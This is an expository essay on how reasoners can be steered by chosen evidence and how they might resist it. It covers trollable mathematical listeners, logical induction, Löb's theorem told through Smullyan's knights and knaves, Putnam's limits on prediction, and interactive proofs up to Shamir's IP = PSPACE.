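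The listener therefore has no bounded immunity. The proof doesn't require x to be undecidable in arithmetic. If x is a theorem whose proof she hasn't seen, he can make her almost certain that it is false, and she will stay that way until somebody shows her a proof of x.

The persuader needs no mathematical insight. He can list theorems one after another and compute her credences until he finds a theorem that has the effect he wants. The proof guarantees that the search will end but sets no limit on how long it takes.

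### What the persuader leaves out

The persuader misleads the listener by announcing only that x implies t, when he knows the stronger fact that t is true. Suppose that in the example she also gave t a probability of 1/2 if x is false. If he then announced t, she would rule out 250 of the 500 possibilities in which x is false, and her credence in x would return to 0.5.

A listener who read the persuader's proof of "x implies t" might notice that it proves t without using x. She would then learn t as well, and her credence in x might not fall. The result applies to listeners who condition only on the statement and trust that it has a proof, as mathematicians often do with results outside their own field.

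She is still immune on average by her own probabilities, because she thought "x implies t" had a 0.25 chance of being false, and learning that it was false would have raised her credence in x to 1. But "x implies t" is a theorem, so she was never going to learn that it was false, which the persuader knew and she didn't.

One possible remedy is to condition on the statement having a proof, and not just on the statement. Demski studied listeners who do this and who also accept that whatever arithmetic proves is true. The persuader can still lower their credence in x as far as he likes while they are unsure whether arithmetic refutes x, and raise it as far as he likes while they are unsure whether arithmetic proves x. For some sentences they stay unsure of both forever, so he can move their credence back and forth between values near 0 and values near 1 without it ever settling. Demski's *An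 Untrollable Mathematician* (2018) calls this weakness "trollability".

Demski worried more about mathematicians misleading themselves than about hostile persuaders. Someone working alone learns theorems in the order she happens to prove them, and an unlucky order could move her credences as far as a persuader could.

### One procedure for every listener

Demski described a single persuasion procedure that works on every listener of the type he had studied. Even a clever listener of this type therefore can't protect herself by studying the persuader's habits, although she would learn little from hearing a theorem she could predict.

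The persuader writes a program that lists all the theorems of arithmetic, t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on, in any order. He then announces "x implies t₁", "x implies t₂" and continues through the list. He doesn't need to know anything about the reasoner, including which theorems she finds improbable.

The same impossibility that allowed him to halve her odds explains why this works. For a listener who conditions on the statements themselves, the argument goes as follows:

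1. After n announcements, he has multiplied the odds of x by the probability she originally gave, if x were true, to the first n theorems all being true.
2. This number can never rise. If it doesn't fall towards 0, it must level off at some positive value.
3. If it levelled off, then after enough announcements she would be more than 90 per cent sure that all the remaining theorems are true if x is.
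4. She would then give every theorem a probability above 0.9 given x, and every refutable sentence a probability below 0.1. A program could use her credences to separate them, which is impossible.

So the number falls towards 0, and her credence in x falls with it.

He can still steer her even if she gets better at predicting him. Suppose she gives the first theorem a probability of 1/2, the next 2/3, the next 3/4 and so on, always given x and what she has already heard. She is soon nearly certain of each theorem before he announces it, but the product of these probabilities after n announcements is 1/(n + 1), so 999 announcements reduce the odds of x a thousandfold. If her probabilities were 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on, the product would never fall below 1/2. But no computable listener of this type can learn to predict all the theorems that quickly, even if she has far more computing power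 than he does and he follows a simple order.

The reasoner could protect herself by proving theorems before the persuader announces them, since she learns nothing from a theorem she already knows. This works only if she chooses the order of her proofs independently of him. If she works on whatever she expects him to announce next, he steers her just as effectively as before. Even an order she chooses independently might be misleading.

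### Eisenstat's sampled sentences

Sam Eisenstat designed a listener who conditions on what she hears but whom nobody can steer in this way. She treats the theorems that people announce as though nature were drawing them at random:

1. Every sentence has a positive sampling weight, and all the weights add up to 1.
2. Nature repeatedly draws sentences according to their weights and writes them in a list, discarding any that propositional logic shows to be inconsistent with the list so far.
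3. The listener's credence in a sentence S is the probability that S will appear somewhere in the list.
4. When somebody announces a theorem, she conditions on its being the next sentence in the list.

As long as the list doesn't settle S, nature might draw S next with a probability at least equal to its weight, so her credence in S can't fall below that weight. Nature might also draw the negation of S, so her credence can't rise above 1 minus the weight of the negation. These limits give her bounded immunity. If both weights are 0.05, her credence stays between 0.05 and 0.95 until the theorems settle S, whichever theorems the persuader announces and in whatever order.

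A small example shows how she differs from the listener in the table. Suppose that x, t and their negations share practically all the weight equally, with about 1/4 each. Her credence in x starts at 0.5. After the persuader announces "x implies t", there are four possibilities for the next sentence:

- Nature draws x, so x is true.
- Nature draws the negation of x, so x is false.
- Nature draws the negation of t. Since x implies t, x is false.
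- Nature draws t. It is then equally likely to draw x or the negation of x.

Her credence in x is therefore 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/4, or 0.375, and no number of theorems of this kind could lower it below 0.25. The ordinary listener's credence fell to 0.33, and another such theorem would have lowered it to 0.2.

The ordinary listener considers a fixed set of ways x could be true, and each announcement rules out half of those that remain. Eisenstat's listener thinks x always has the same minimum chance of being the next sentence, however many announcements she has heard.

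Demski also gives Eisenstat's proof that her credences converge. Suppose S has a weight of 0.01. We can choose a finite set of sentences, including S, that carries more than 0.9999 of the total weight. In repeated draws, S is more than 99 per cent likely to turn up before any sentence outside the set. There are only finitely many ways to label the sentences in the set true or false, so after some time the announcements have ruled out every combination they will ever rule out. New theorems that connect S to sentences outside the set then hardly affect her credence in S. The value it approaches depends only on which theorems people eventually announce, so in the long run the persuader gains nothing by choosing their order. The figures in this example are based on a more careful version of the proof, supplied by a reader who found one step hard to follow.

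### The limits of Eisenstat's method

The bound protects only a few sentences well. Since the weights add up to 1, at most 100 sentences can have a weight of 0.01 or more. To keep her credence in a sentence between 0.01 and 0.99, both the sentence and its negation need that much weight, so at most 50 pairs can be protected this way. The number is also finite for any other fixed margin. A reader who raised this objection added that mathematics is full of infinite families of similar sentences, such as the claims that a formula holds for 1, for 2, for 3 and so on. It would be odd to protect only the first few members of such a family.

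Another difficulty is that mathematicians seem to learn more from failed attempts than Eisenstat's listener can. Most computer scientists doubt that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, partly because many of the ways this could have been true have been ruled out. The listener doesn't treat the unproved claim as having a fixed number of ways to be true, so she can give this kind of evidence only limited weight.

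Demski's own criticism was that the reasoner learns very little. Suppose somebody announces theorems showing that a certain program prints an even number when given 1, when given 2 and so on up to 1,000. Most people would expect the pattern to continue, but her belief about 1,001 still depends mostly on that claim's original weight, because nothing in propositional logic connects it to the others. She also doesn't learn about the persuader. If he has announced only theorems unfavourable to x for a year, she still expects the next announcement to be a random draw.

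Appel (2018), in *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, tried to add learning to the method. In Appel's version, nature also draws small programs that accept or reject proposed sentences. A program is removed if it rejects a sentence already in the list. When the surviving programs disagree about a new sentence, the side with more weight is more likely to win. Programs that match real patterns in mathematics should survive, and the listener should come to trust them.

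Appel described several of the supporting arguments as handwaving, and then found a problem with one of them. A program that states a true pattern can eventually reject both a sentence and its negation. The method removes programs that do this, so the listener may become almost certain that a pattern that has always held will one day stop holding.

### Honest speakers and computable listeners

Eisenstat's listener can't learn much about the speaker because she considers only one account of how he chooses his statements. In 2020, Demski argued that listeners who consider many accounts have a different problem. He claimed that no listener who conditions on a speaker's statements can have all of these properties:

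- **A rich hypothesis space.** For any set of sentences that some program could list, she gives some probability to the speaker eventually stating all of them.
- **Trust in the speaker's honesty.** She is certain that whatever he says is true, although he may choose what to say.
- **Minimal consistency.** Her credences in a sentence and its negation never add up to more than 1.
- **Computable beliefs.** A program can compute her credences.

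The argument again depends on the fact that no program can separate the theorems of arithmetic from the refutable sentences. Since a program can list the theorems, the listener must give a nonzero probability to the speaker eventually stating all of them. Some series of statements would raise this probability above 0.9. She would then be more than 90 per cent confident, for any given theorem, that he will eventually state it. Because she trusts him, she must be at least that confident that the theorem is true. Minimal consistency keeps her credence in every refutable sentence below 0.1. Her credences therefore separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, so no program can compute them.

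Demski called this a theorem/conjecture because he had sketched the proof without formally stating every definition. The reasoning seems sound if "some probability" means a fixed probability above 0 for the speaker's whole series of statements. A listener who updates by conditioning must then expect that, if the hypothesis is true, enough evidence will make her nearly certain of it.

A little distrust doesn't solve the problem. If she gave each theorem only a 0.9 chance of being true given that he states it at some point, her credence would still be above 0.81 in every theorem and below 0.19 in every refutable sentence. Eisenstat's listener avoids the problem because she lacks a rich hypothesis space.

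This result limits the usual advice for dealing with persuaders who choose their evidence, which is to condition on both what a speaker said and how he chose to say it. In Demski's argument, the speaker may be a simple program that lists theorems, and the listener may have a perfect description of that program among her hypotheses. But the description implies that the program will eventually list every theorem, and no computable listener can work out all the consequences of that. Demski accepted a reader's summary that knowing why someone made a statement may, in the worst case, require knowing everything that person will ever say.

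Most listeners don't need to consider every set of sentences that a program could list, so the result may matter little in practice. *The impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news* describes a more familiar case, in which a reader follows news sources from two political camps without knowing how reliable each source is. If she believes either camp, she will find most of its sources believable and most of the other camp's unbelievable, so her starting point may decide which camp she ends up trusting. A commenter on the essay asked for a mathematical statement and a proof, and pointed out that readers can often check a story against the text of a law, a court ruling or a scientific paper. The example shows that partisan news can be hard to analyse rationally, but not that it is impossible to do so.

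Hilary Putnam described a related limit in 1963. He argued that every computable method of predicting a series fails on some series that a program could produce, because the program can work out what the method will predict and then print something else. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) extends this research with further limits on computable inductive logics, which are systematic ways of giving credences to sentences.

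### Logical induction

Garrabrant and his colleagues drop the requirement that a reasoner change her credences by conditioning, and treat her credences as prices. If her credence in a sentence is 0.75, she will buy or sell a share in it for 75 cents. The share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day, she sees a few more theorems and announces new prices.

Suppose traders look for mistakes in her prices, and she always gives "1 + 1 = 2" a credence of 0.5. A trader who buys one share a day gains 50 cents on each, and the gains are certain once somebody has proved the sentence. His profit grows without limit, although he never has more than a fixed sum at risk. *Logical Induction* calls this exploiting her. A logical inductor is a reasoner whom no trader can exploit if the time he spends planning each day's trades grows no faster than some fixed power of the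 number of days so far.

Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose arithmetic proves "A or B" but proves neither A nor B. A trader buys ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents, for a total of $5. When somebody proves "A or B", the shares must be worth at least $10 together, because at least one of the two sentences is true. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that this method of valuing shares distinguishes logical induction from a market in provability. If shares paid out only when somebody proved the sentence, a sentence and its negation would both be worth nothing when neither could be proved. In logical induction, their prices add up to $1 in the long run.

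Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can be a logical inductor for any series of theorems that another program could produce. They also proved that its credence in each sentence eventually settles. If its credence in x kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6 forever, a trader could buy a share whenever the price was below 40 cents and sell it whenever the price was above 60 cents, gaining at least 20 cents each time. No trader can exploit a logical inductor, so its credence can't keep moving like this.

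A persuader therefore can't keep a logical inductor's credences from settling by choosing the order of the theorems, even if he watches the credences and chooses each theorem in response, as long as a program could follow his strategy. If arithmetic neither proves nor refutes a sentence x, the credence in x settles strictly between 0 and 1. How close it can come to 0 or 1 depends on how complicated x is.

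But these guarantees concern the long run. They don't limit how far he can move the credence in the meantime or how long it may take to recover, so a logical inductor may be badly wrong about x for any length of time before it settles. Eisenstat's listener, by contrast, has bounded immunity from the first announcement to the last.

In return, a logical inductor learns far more. Suppose a slow program always prints 0, 1 or 2, but no single proof covers every input. Running the program on any one input proves the claim for that input, but each run takes longer than the one before. After seeing enough of these proofs, a logical inductor becomes nearly certain of the claim for new inputs, long before anyone could finish running the program on them. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying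 enough of the earlier ones. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) name this ability to outpace proof as one of the method's main attractions.

A logical inductor's credences may be incoherent on any given day. It might be confident of A and of "A implies B" but still doubt B, and become coherent only as traders profit from the mismatch. If rationality required coherent credences at all times, a logical inductor would be irrational, but so would every other computable reasoner, because none can be coherent about everything that arithmetic implies.

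No computable method can meet every reasonable demand, even in the long run. According to *Logical Induction*, Will Sawin and Demski proved in 2013 that no program can even approximate a set of beliefs that meets a weak standard of coherence, avoids unsupported certainty about mathematics and becomes certain of a general claim as all its instances are confirmed. Logical inductors don't meet the last of these demands. A logical inductor may see that a formula holds for 1, 2, 3 and so on, yet never approach certainty that it holds for every number.

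The method is also far too slow to use. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", and they prove only weak bounds on how quickly its credences improve.

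## Self-referential claims and reasoners that trust themselves

The proof that no program can separate theorems from refutable sentences uses a program that refers to its own output. A review essay in Inference (2021) compares this technique, self-reference, to Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde, because logicians use it to prove some of their deepest theorems but it also produces paradoxes. A claim about what a listener will believe is self-referential when the listener herself considers it. One such claim can lead her to believe something she has no evidence for, and another is true, but she can't believe it without making a mistake.

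### A cure that works if you believe in it

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a theorem about what formal systems can prove. Raymond Smullyan retold it as a story about belief in *Forever Undecided* (1987). A traveller with rheumatism asks her doctor whether the mineral baths on a certain island work. He replies that the cure is largely psychological and will work if she believes it will. She trusts him, but on the island she starts to worry because she has no evidence that the cure will work or that she will ever believe it will.

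Every native of an island is either a knight, who makes only true statements, or a knave, who makes only false ones. One of them tells a reasoner, "If you ever believe I'm a knight, then the cure will work." She thinks about this and becomes certain that the cure will work.

Smullyan makes four assumptions about how she reasons:

1. She believes every truth of elementary logic, and if she believes X and "if X then Y", she comes to believe Y.
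2. She knows that she draws conclusions in this way.
3. Whenever she believes something, she also believes that she believes it.
4. She knows this about herself too.

She also believes her doctor and the rules about knights and knaves. Her reasoning goes as follows:

1. Suppose I come to believe that this native is a knight. I will then believe what he told me, which is that if I believe he is a knight, the cure will work.
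2. I will also believe that I believe he is a knight.
3. From these two beliefs, I will conclude that the cure will work.
4. My doctor says that if I believe the cure will work, it will.
5. So if I ever believe that the native is a knight, the cure will work. That is exactly what he said, so he is a knight.
6. I now believe that he is a knight, so the cure will work.

Steps 1 and 3 need assumption 2, step 2 needs assumption 4, and step 6 needs assumption 3. Carroll's Tortoise would not have been persuaded, because he lacks even assumption 1.

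The traveller's new belief is true if the doctor is right, but if he is wrong, she is now certain of a cure that may fail. The native doesn't need to know anything about medicine, and the rules of the island don't have to be true, as long as the traveller believes them.

The same reasoning works even when believing a claim does nothing to make it true. Suppose a juror trusts her own judgement so much that she accepts "if I come to believe that the defendant is guilty, then he is guilty". If she reasons like the traveller, this trust lets the prosecutor persuade her without evidence. He only has to find a native who will tell her, "If you ever believe I'm a knight, then the defendant is guilty." If she is equally sure that she would never wrongly believe him innocent, the defence can convince her of his innocence in the same way, and her beliefs will contradict each other.

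Löb was answering a question from another logician, Leon Henkin, about a sentence that is true exactly when a formal system can prove it. In Smullyan's version, a native tells the traveller, "You will believe that I am a knight." It seems that she might believe him, which would make him a knight, or might never believe him, which would make him a knave. But she can see that if she believes he is a knight, he is one. A second native then tells her, "If you ever believe that I am a knight, then the first native is a knight too." By the same reasoning as before, she concludes that the first native is a knight, and her belief makes his statement true. If the first native instead says, "You will never believe that I am a knave," similar help from a second native leads her to conclude, correctly, that the first is a knave.

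### What a cautious reasoner can give up

The traveller could doubt the rules of the island, so that the native's remark would prove nothing. Smullyan recommends this, and a human visitor loses very little by doing it. A formal system for arithmetic cannot do the same. For any claim p, it can construct a sentence that corresponds to the native's remark, and it can prove that this sentence is true exactly when "if this sentence is provable, then p" is true. Löb's theorem follows: if the system proves "if p is provable, then p", it also proves p.

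A reasoner in this position can still refuse to accept "if I believe it, it is true" about any claim she doesn't already believe. Smullyan calls such a reasoner modest. A modest traveller would not accept her doctor's statement unless she already believed the cure would work.

The drawback of modesty is that she can't assume that her future beliefs will be true. Suppose a reliable friend tells her that she will one day believe a certain theorem. She can't infer that the theorem is true, because she would need the premise that if she believes it, it is true.

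A modest reasoner can't believe that she is consistent without becoming inconsistent. To do so, she must believe that she will never believe that 0 = 1. Since 0 = 1 is false, this amounts to believing "if I believe that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Because she is modest, she believes that only if she already believes that 0 = 1.

She may still be consistent, and other people can know that she is. Smullyan points out that mathematicians can prove that arithmetic is consistent, although arithmetic can't prove this itself. Similarly, the listeners Demski studied could accept that whatever arithmetic proves is true, because they were trusting arithmetic rather than themselves.

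*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) examines the same problem in the formal logics that philosophers and game theorists use to describe knowledge and belief. The most common logic of knowledge has an axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. If the agent can reason about self-referential sentences, Löb's argument shows that she knows every sentence, including the false ones. Ahrenbach is unwilling to drop the axiom, because nearly all philosophers have held that nobody can know something false. He also thinks that a logic without self-referential sentences would not describe human beings, who plainly understand them. Every standard logic of this type includes the assumptions about drawing conclusions, so the natural one to give up is assumption 4, which logicians call positive introspection.

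Without assumption 4, the traveller can't get past step 2. She would notice each of her beliefs when she formed it, but she could not predict that she would. This small, odd gap in her self-knowledge protects her only against arguments like the native's. Other self-referential statements can trap a reasoner who trusts herself, even if she knows nothing about how she forms beliefs.

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, an essay on an internet forum, rejects the whole approach. It argues that a purely formal logic is a poor model of how real agents reason, and that the difficulties have no basis once the model is corrected. This is plausible for people. A real traveller might well notice that the doctor's statement is consistent with her believing in the cure or not, and remain undecided. But a program that accepts exactly what its axioms prove does not have that option, and Löb's theorem applies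 to it whether or not it resembles a person.

### A truth that an accurate reasoner cannot believe

Suppose the native had instead said, "You will never believe that I am a knight." Suppose also that the rules of the island hold and that the traveller never has a false belief. If she ever believed that he was a knight, his statement would be false, so he would be a knave and her belief would be false. So she will never believe that he is a knight. His statement is therefore true, and he is a knight.

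As long as she remains accurate, no argument can persuade her that he is a knight, even though he is one and any onlooker can work that out. She can't believe that he is a knave either, since that is false. Smullyan calls a reasoner "forever undecided" about a claim if she will never believe either the claim or its negation.

She may be as good a logician as the onlooker, so it is natural to ask why she can't follow the same proof. The proof has the premise that she is always accurate, which the onlooker knows and she does not. If she believed it, she would reason as follows:

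1. Suppose he is a knave. Then his statement is false, so I will come to believe that he is a knight.
2. I am never wrong, so he will really be a knight.
3. He can't be both, so he is not a knave. He is a knight.

She now believes what he said she would never believe, so his statement is false and she has made a mistake. Smullyan writes that such a reasoner "has been justly punished for his conceit". The mistake requires only ordinary logic and confidence in her own accuracy, so giving up assumption 4 would not have prevented it.

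Even if the traveller is sure only that she will never contradict herself, the native's statement makes her contradict herself, provided she satisfies all four assumptions. This corresponds to Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which implies that arithmetic can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

The accurate traveller is totally immune to persuasion about whether the native is a knight because believing the truth would make it false, not because she is stubborn or inattentive. The woman in MacKay's argument is in a similar position regarding the sealed description of her brain. A reasoner who can never be led into a false belief therefore can't be open to every truth, though the truths she must miss may all be as peculiar as this one.

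A visitor can also avoid believing the native without being accurate. Smullyan points out that the native could truthfully make the same statement to a corpse. The native could also make it to a visitor who is deaf, or to one who finds it interesting but walks away without thinking about it.

A speaker can attach this kind of statement to any subject. In another of Smullyan's examples, a theology professor tells a student that God exists if and only if the student will never believe that He does. If the student believes the professor and believes that her own beliefs are always accurate, she will conclude that God exists and that she does not believe it. But she now believes that God exists, so if the professor's statement is true, God does not exist.

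If she believes the professor but doesn't vouch for her own accuracy, she can't come to believe in God without contradicting herself. The professor's statement would commit her to thinking that she doesn't believe in God, and by assumption 3 she would notice that she does. A trusted speaker could use this method to make a listener resist one answer to an open question, whatever evidence she later received for it. The obvious remedy is to stop believing the professor. He would need remarkable evidence for the claim that God's existence depends on a student's opinions, and strong evidence that God exists would be a good reason to doubt him.

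### Series that defeat any computable predictor

A listener can also try to protect herself by learning from experience. Putnam argued that every computable method of prediction fails on some computable series, which limits how well this can work. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains that Putnam was attacking the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's search for a universal formal method of learning from evidence.

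Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, gives a short proof for series of 0s and 1s, which builds the series by always writing the symbol that the predictor did not predict. Suppose, for example, that a program predicts whichever symbol has been more common so far, or 0 if there is a tie:

| Series so far | Prediction | Symbol written |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | 0 | 1 |
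| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |

The series alternates forever, and the program is wrong every time, although a child would soon see the pattern. A programmer could add a rule that continues any series that has alternated so far. The improved program would do well on this series, but the same construction would produce another series, beginning 1, 1, 0, 0, that it gets wrong.

Each of these series is easy for some other program to predict because, as Legg points out, the program that generates a series can also serve as its predictor. So although every computable predictor fails on some series, there is no computable series on which every predictor fails.

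Giving probabilities instead of definite predictions doesn't avoid the problem. The builder of the series can always write a symbol that the listener gave a probability of at most 1/2. The listener will then never do better than someone who always gives both symbols a probability of 1/2.

But keeping a listener wrong is much easier than making her believe a chosen falsehood. The builder has to write whichever symbol she considers less likely, so her own predictions largely determine the series. If she always gives each symbol a probability of 1/2, he can stop her from learning the pattern but can't make her confident of anything false.

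He also defeats her by changing the facts to contradict her predictions, as Ismael's box does when it flashes the colour nobody predicted. A prosecutor can't do this, because the defendant was already guilty or innocent before the juror formed an opinion. To persuade the juror of a particular falsehood, the prosecutor has to change her belief about a fixed fact, as a persuader can do with well-chosen theorems. Putnam's argument therefore shows that every computable predictor is vulnerable to error, but not that anyone can choose what it believes.

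A listener can also protect herself against all opponents below a given level of complexity, but only if she is about that complex herself. Legg proves that, for any number n, some predictor eventually learns to predict every series that a program of at most n bits can generate. Such a predictor must itself take roughly n bits to specify, because a program only slightly longer than the predictor can generate a series that defeats it.

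The American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor in 1964 that no computable series can keep wrong. It averages the predictions of all computable predictors, giving each a starting weight and then increasing the weights of those that predict well. Sterkenburg measures its performance by a loss equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the symbol that appeared. With logarithms to base 2, a probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit and a probability of 1/4 costs 2 bits. The average predictor's total loss can exceed that of any one predictor by at most

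−log₂(that predictor's starting weight)

If a predictor starts with a weight of 1/1,024, the average predictor loses at most 10 bits more than that predictor, however long the series is. For any computable series, one of the predictors in the average gets every symbol right and loses nothing. The average predictor's total loss on that series is therefore finite, so its predictions must approach certainty in the correct symbols.

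It escapes Putnam's argument because no program can compute its predictions, so a builder can't run it to find out which symbol to write. For the same reason, a listener can't run it to find out what to believe.

### Explanations that later observations never contradict

Putnam used a predictor's own workings to construct a series that refutes it. In *From Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem to the completeness of bot beliefs*, Pavlovic and Pavlovic (2023) instead use self-reference to construct explanations that nothing refutes. They start from a language that can describe how to interpret its own expressions. Programming languages can do this, since a programmer can use a language to write a program that runs any other program in that language. Pavlovic and Pavlovic also want their results to cover scientific theories and beliefs about the world. They sketch how a language for these might work,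 but they assume without proof that it can interpret itself.

Pavlovic and Pavlovic's first result is about situations where the outcome depends on which explanation people accept. In one example, the witches tell Macbeth that he will be king, and he then kills the king. In another, a new social network has to convince its first users that most of their friends have already joined. They prove that every such situation has a self-confirming explanation, whose predictions match what happens when people accept it.

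The result guarantees an explanation that makes no false prediction, but the explanation may make no prediction at all. It can therefore hold even for the contrarian who always does the opposite of what people announce. An explanation in a programming language is a program, and programs can run forever without giving an answer. To predict the contrarian, the program has to work out what he will do, which depends on its own prediction, so it has to run itself first and never finishes.

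Their second result is about processes with an internal state that people may not be able to observe. For example, a vending machine might drop a drink after every third coin. A good explanation of the machine has to predict what it will do when someone inserts a coin, and how the explanation itself should change afterwards. Someone who thinks the machine has counted two coins should expect a drink after the next one, and then think the count has returned to zero.

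Pavlovic and Pavlovic prove that any process their language can describe has an explanation that always predicts each output correctly and, after each input, changes into a correct explanation of the next state. People can test the explanation with every input they give, but it will stay consistent with everything the process does.

They call such explanations testable but unfalsifiable, and compare them to religions, which they say explain all future observations. They suggest that chatbots and other automated learners may form false beliefs of this kind and keep them no matter what they observe later.

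Their proof doesn't establish this. The explanation it constructs correctly predicts the process's outputs, so no output contradicts it. It could be false only about things that don't affect the outputs. For example, someone who believed that a small man inside the machine was counting the coins would expect the same drinks as everyone else, and she could insert any number of coins without discovering her mistake. But if opening the machine counts as an input, what people see inside is an output, and the explanation has to predict that correctly too.

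The proof also builds the explanation from a complete description of the process. It doesn't show that a learner who only observed the process would find that explanation, or that a persuader could get anyone to accept a false one. Pavlovic and Pavlovic acknowledge that they have tested their constructions only on toy examples and "may be just toying with logic".

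## Checkers that cannot be persuaded of falsehoods

A fairly simple computer program can be immune to mathematical falsehoods. A persuader gives it a claim and a proposed proof, which is a list of statements in a formal language that ends with the claim. The program checks whether each statement is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by one of a few fixed rules, such as modus ponens, which Carroll's Tortoise lacked. It accepts the claim only if every statement passes.

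If the axioms are true and the rules never lead from truths to a falsehood, every statement that passes the check is true, including the conclusion. It doesn't matter who wrote the proof or why. A prosecutor can mislead a juror by showing her one matching fibre and hiding nine that didn't match, but a mathematician who hides nine failed proofs misleads nobody, because the failures have no bearing on whether the tenth is valid.

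Unlike the juror who made up her mind before hearing the evidence, a proof checker can still be persuaded of truths. It accepts any claim that the axioms prove, once someone supplies the proof. If a proof fails, the checker draws no conclusion about the claim, which may still be true. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that the checker will never accept some truths.

Many proofs are quick to check. Anyone can confirm that 8,633 is not prime by multiplying 89 by 97, even if finding those factors took a long time. Computer scientists call questions like this NP, meaning that every true claim has a written proof that is short and quick to check. "Short" and "quick" mean that the proof's length and the checking time grow no faster than some fixed power of the claim's length.

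Other claims seem to have no short written proof. A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them, and two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one can turn it into the other. A persuader can prove that two graphs are isomorphic by writing down the relabelling. To prove that they are not, he could check every relabelling, but 20 points can be relabelled in more than two quintillion ways. Quicker methods exist, but nobody has found a kind of written proof that is short for every pair of non-isomorphic graphs.

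### Interactive proofs

A persuader may still be able to convince a listener of such a claim if she can question him. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, distinguished proofs that a mathematician could write in a book from proofs that a lecturer could explain in class, where students ask questions at crucial points. In their interactive proofs, the persuader has unlimited computing power, while the listener has limited time and a coin to toss. The procedure must have two properties:

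- **Completeness.** If the claim is true, a persuader who follows the procedure will almost certainly get her to accept it.
- **Soundness.** If the claim is false, no persuader can get her to accept it, whatever he does, except with a very small probability.

Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, gave an interactive proof that two graphs are not isomorphic. Each round goes as follows:

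1. The listener tosses a coin in private to choose one of the two graphs.
2. She relabels its points at random and shows the persuader the result.
3. He tells her which graph she started from.
4. She compares his answer with the coin, and rejects his claim if he is wrong.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, the shuffled copy is isomorphic to only one of them, and a persuader with unlimited computing power can always work out which. If the graphs are isomorphic, his claim is false, and the copy is equally likely to have come from either graph. He then has a 1/2 chance of guessing the coin toss correctly in each round, whatever his computing power. His chance of passing every round is 1/1,024 for 10 rounds and 1/1,048,576 for 20.

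As Goldwasser and colleagues point out, the listener only has to trust the randomness of her own coin tosses. She doesn't have to trust the persuader or know anything about him. But she should keep count of how often he tries. If he could start again after every failure, he would have about a 61 per cent chance of getting a false claim through 20 rounds at least once over a million attempts. Requiring 40 rounds each time would reduce that chance to less than one in a million.

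Soundness limits how often false claims pass, but how confident she should be in a claim that has passed also depends on how likely she thought it was beforehand. Passing 20 rounds multiplies the odds of the claim by about a million. If she had given it a one-in-a-billion chance of being true, her credence should now be only about 0.001. Another 20 rounds would raise it to about 0.999.

The small chance of error seems unavoidable. If the listener used no random numbers, the persuader could work out all her questions in advance and write down the whole conversation, which would serve as an ordinary written proof. Goldreich and colleagues report that if she must never accept a false claim, interactive proofs again cover nothing beyond NP. So a listener who won't accept even a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong must do without these proofs, unless the claims they cover turn out to have short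 written proofs.

László Babai independently proposed a version in 1985 in which the persuader sees each of the listener's coin tosses after she makes it. This would ruin the procedure for graphs, since the persuader could work out the right answer from the tosses. But Goldwasser and Michael Sipser later showed that any claim with an interactive proof also has one of Babai's kind, with at most two extra messages. The persuader in such a proof still can't predict the tosses.

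### Shamir's theorem

According to *Lecture Notes 22*, results from 1987 suggested that interactive proofs might not be much more powerful than written ones. In December 1989, Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan found a way to prove how many combinations of true and false make a logical formula true. Their method turns logic into arithmetic. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the formula "x or y" has the value

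x + y − xy

This is 1 unless x and y are both 0. The formula is true in three of the four possible cases, so its values add up to 3. Suppose a persuader claims that they add up to 4. The listener could check four cases herself, but a formula with 100 letters has more than 10³⁰ cases, so she uses a method that also works for long formulas:

1. She adds no cases herself. She asks the persuader to add the two cases for y, leaving x as an unknown, and to give his answer in the form ax + b. The correct answer is x + 1, which is 1 when x is 0 and 2 when x is 1, for a total of 3. To defend a total of 4, he must give a wrong answer, such as 2x + 1.
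2. She chooses a random number from 0 to 999 to replace x. Suppose she chooses 7. His answer now commits him to a total of 15.
3. She replaces x with 7 in the original expression, which becomes 7 + y − 7y. This is 7 when y is 0 and 1 when y is 1. The total is 8, so she rejects his claim.

The graphs of x + 1 and the persuader's wrong answer are two different straight lines, which meet at most once, so his answer can be right for at most one of her thousand numbers. If the formula has 100 letters, she replaces one letter with a number in each round and works out the formula's value only at the end. The expressions may then be curves that meet in several places, but she can make his chance of success as small as she likes by choosing from a larger range of numbers.

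Less than two weeks later, Adi Shamir extended this method to a much larger class of claims. In *IP = PSPACE*, Shamir (1992) proved that the claims with interactive proofs (IP) are exactly those that a program could settle, however long it took, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the claim's length (PSPACE).

PSPACE contains everything in NP, as well as many claims about games. Suppose a persuader says that the first player can force a win from some position in a board game that must end within 100 moves. A written proof might need a reply to every move the opponent could make at every turn. If the opponent had ten choices on each of 50 turns, there would be 10⁵⁰ lines of play. Shamir's theorem implies that for games like this, on boards of any size, the persuader can convince the listener in a fairly short conversation. Barrington and Maciel (2000) note in *Lecture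 14* that, surprisingly, a listener who asks random questions can therefore test a claim as well as a brilliant opponent could.

The theorem doesn't cover every mathematical claim. No program can decide in general whether a sentence is a theorem of arithmetic, so that question is outside PSPACE. The persuader also has to know the answer, and although unlimited computing power doesn't help him defend a falsehood, he may need a great deal of it to show that a true claim is true.

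### What the immunity depends on

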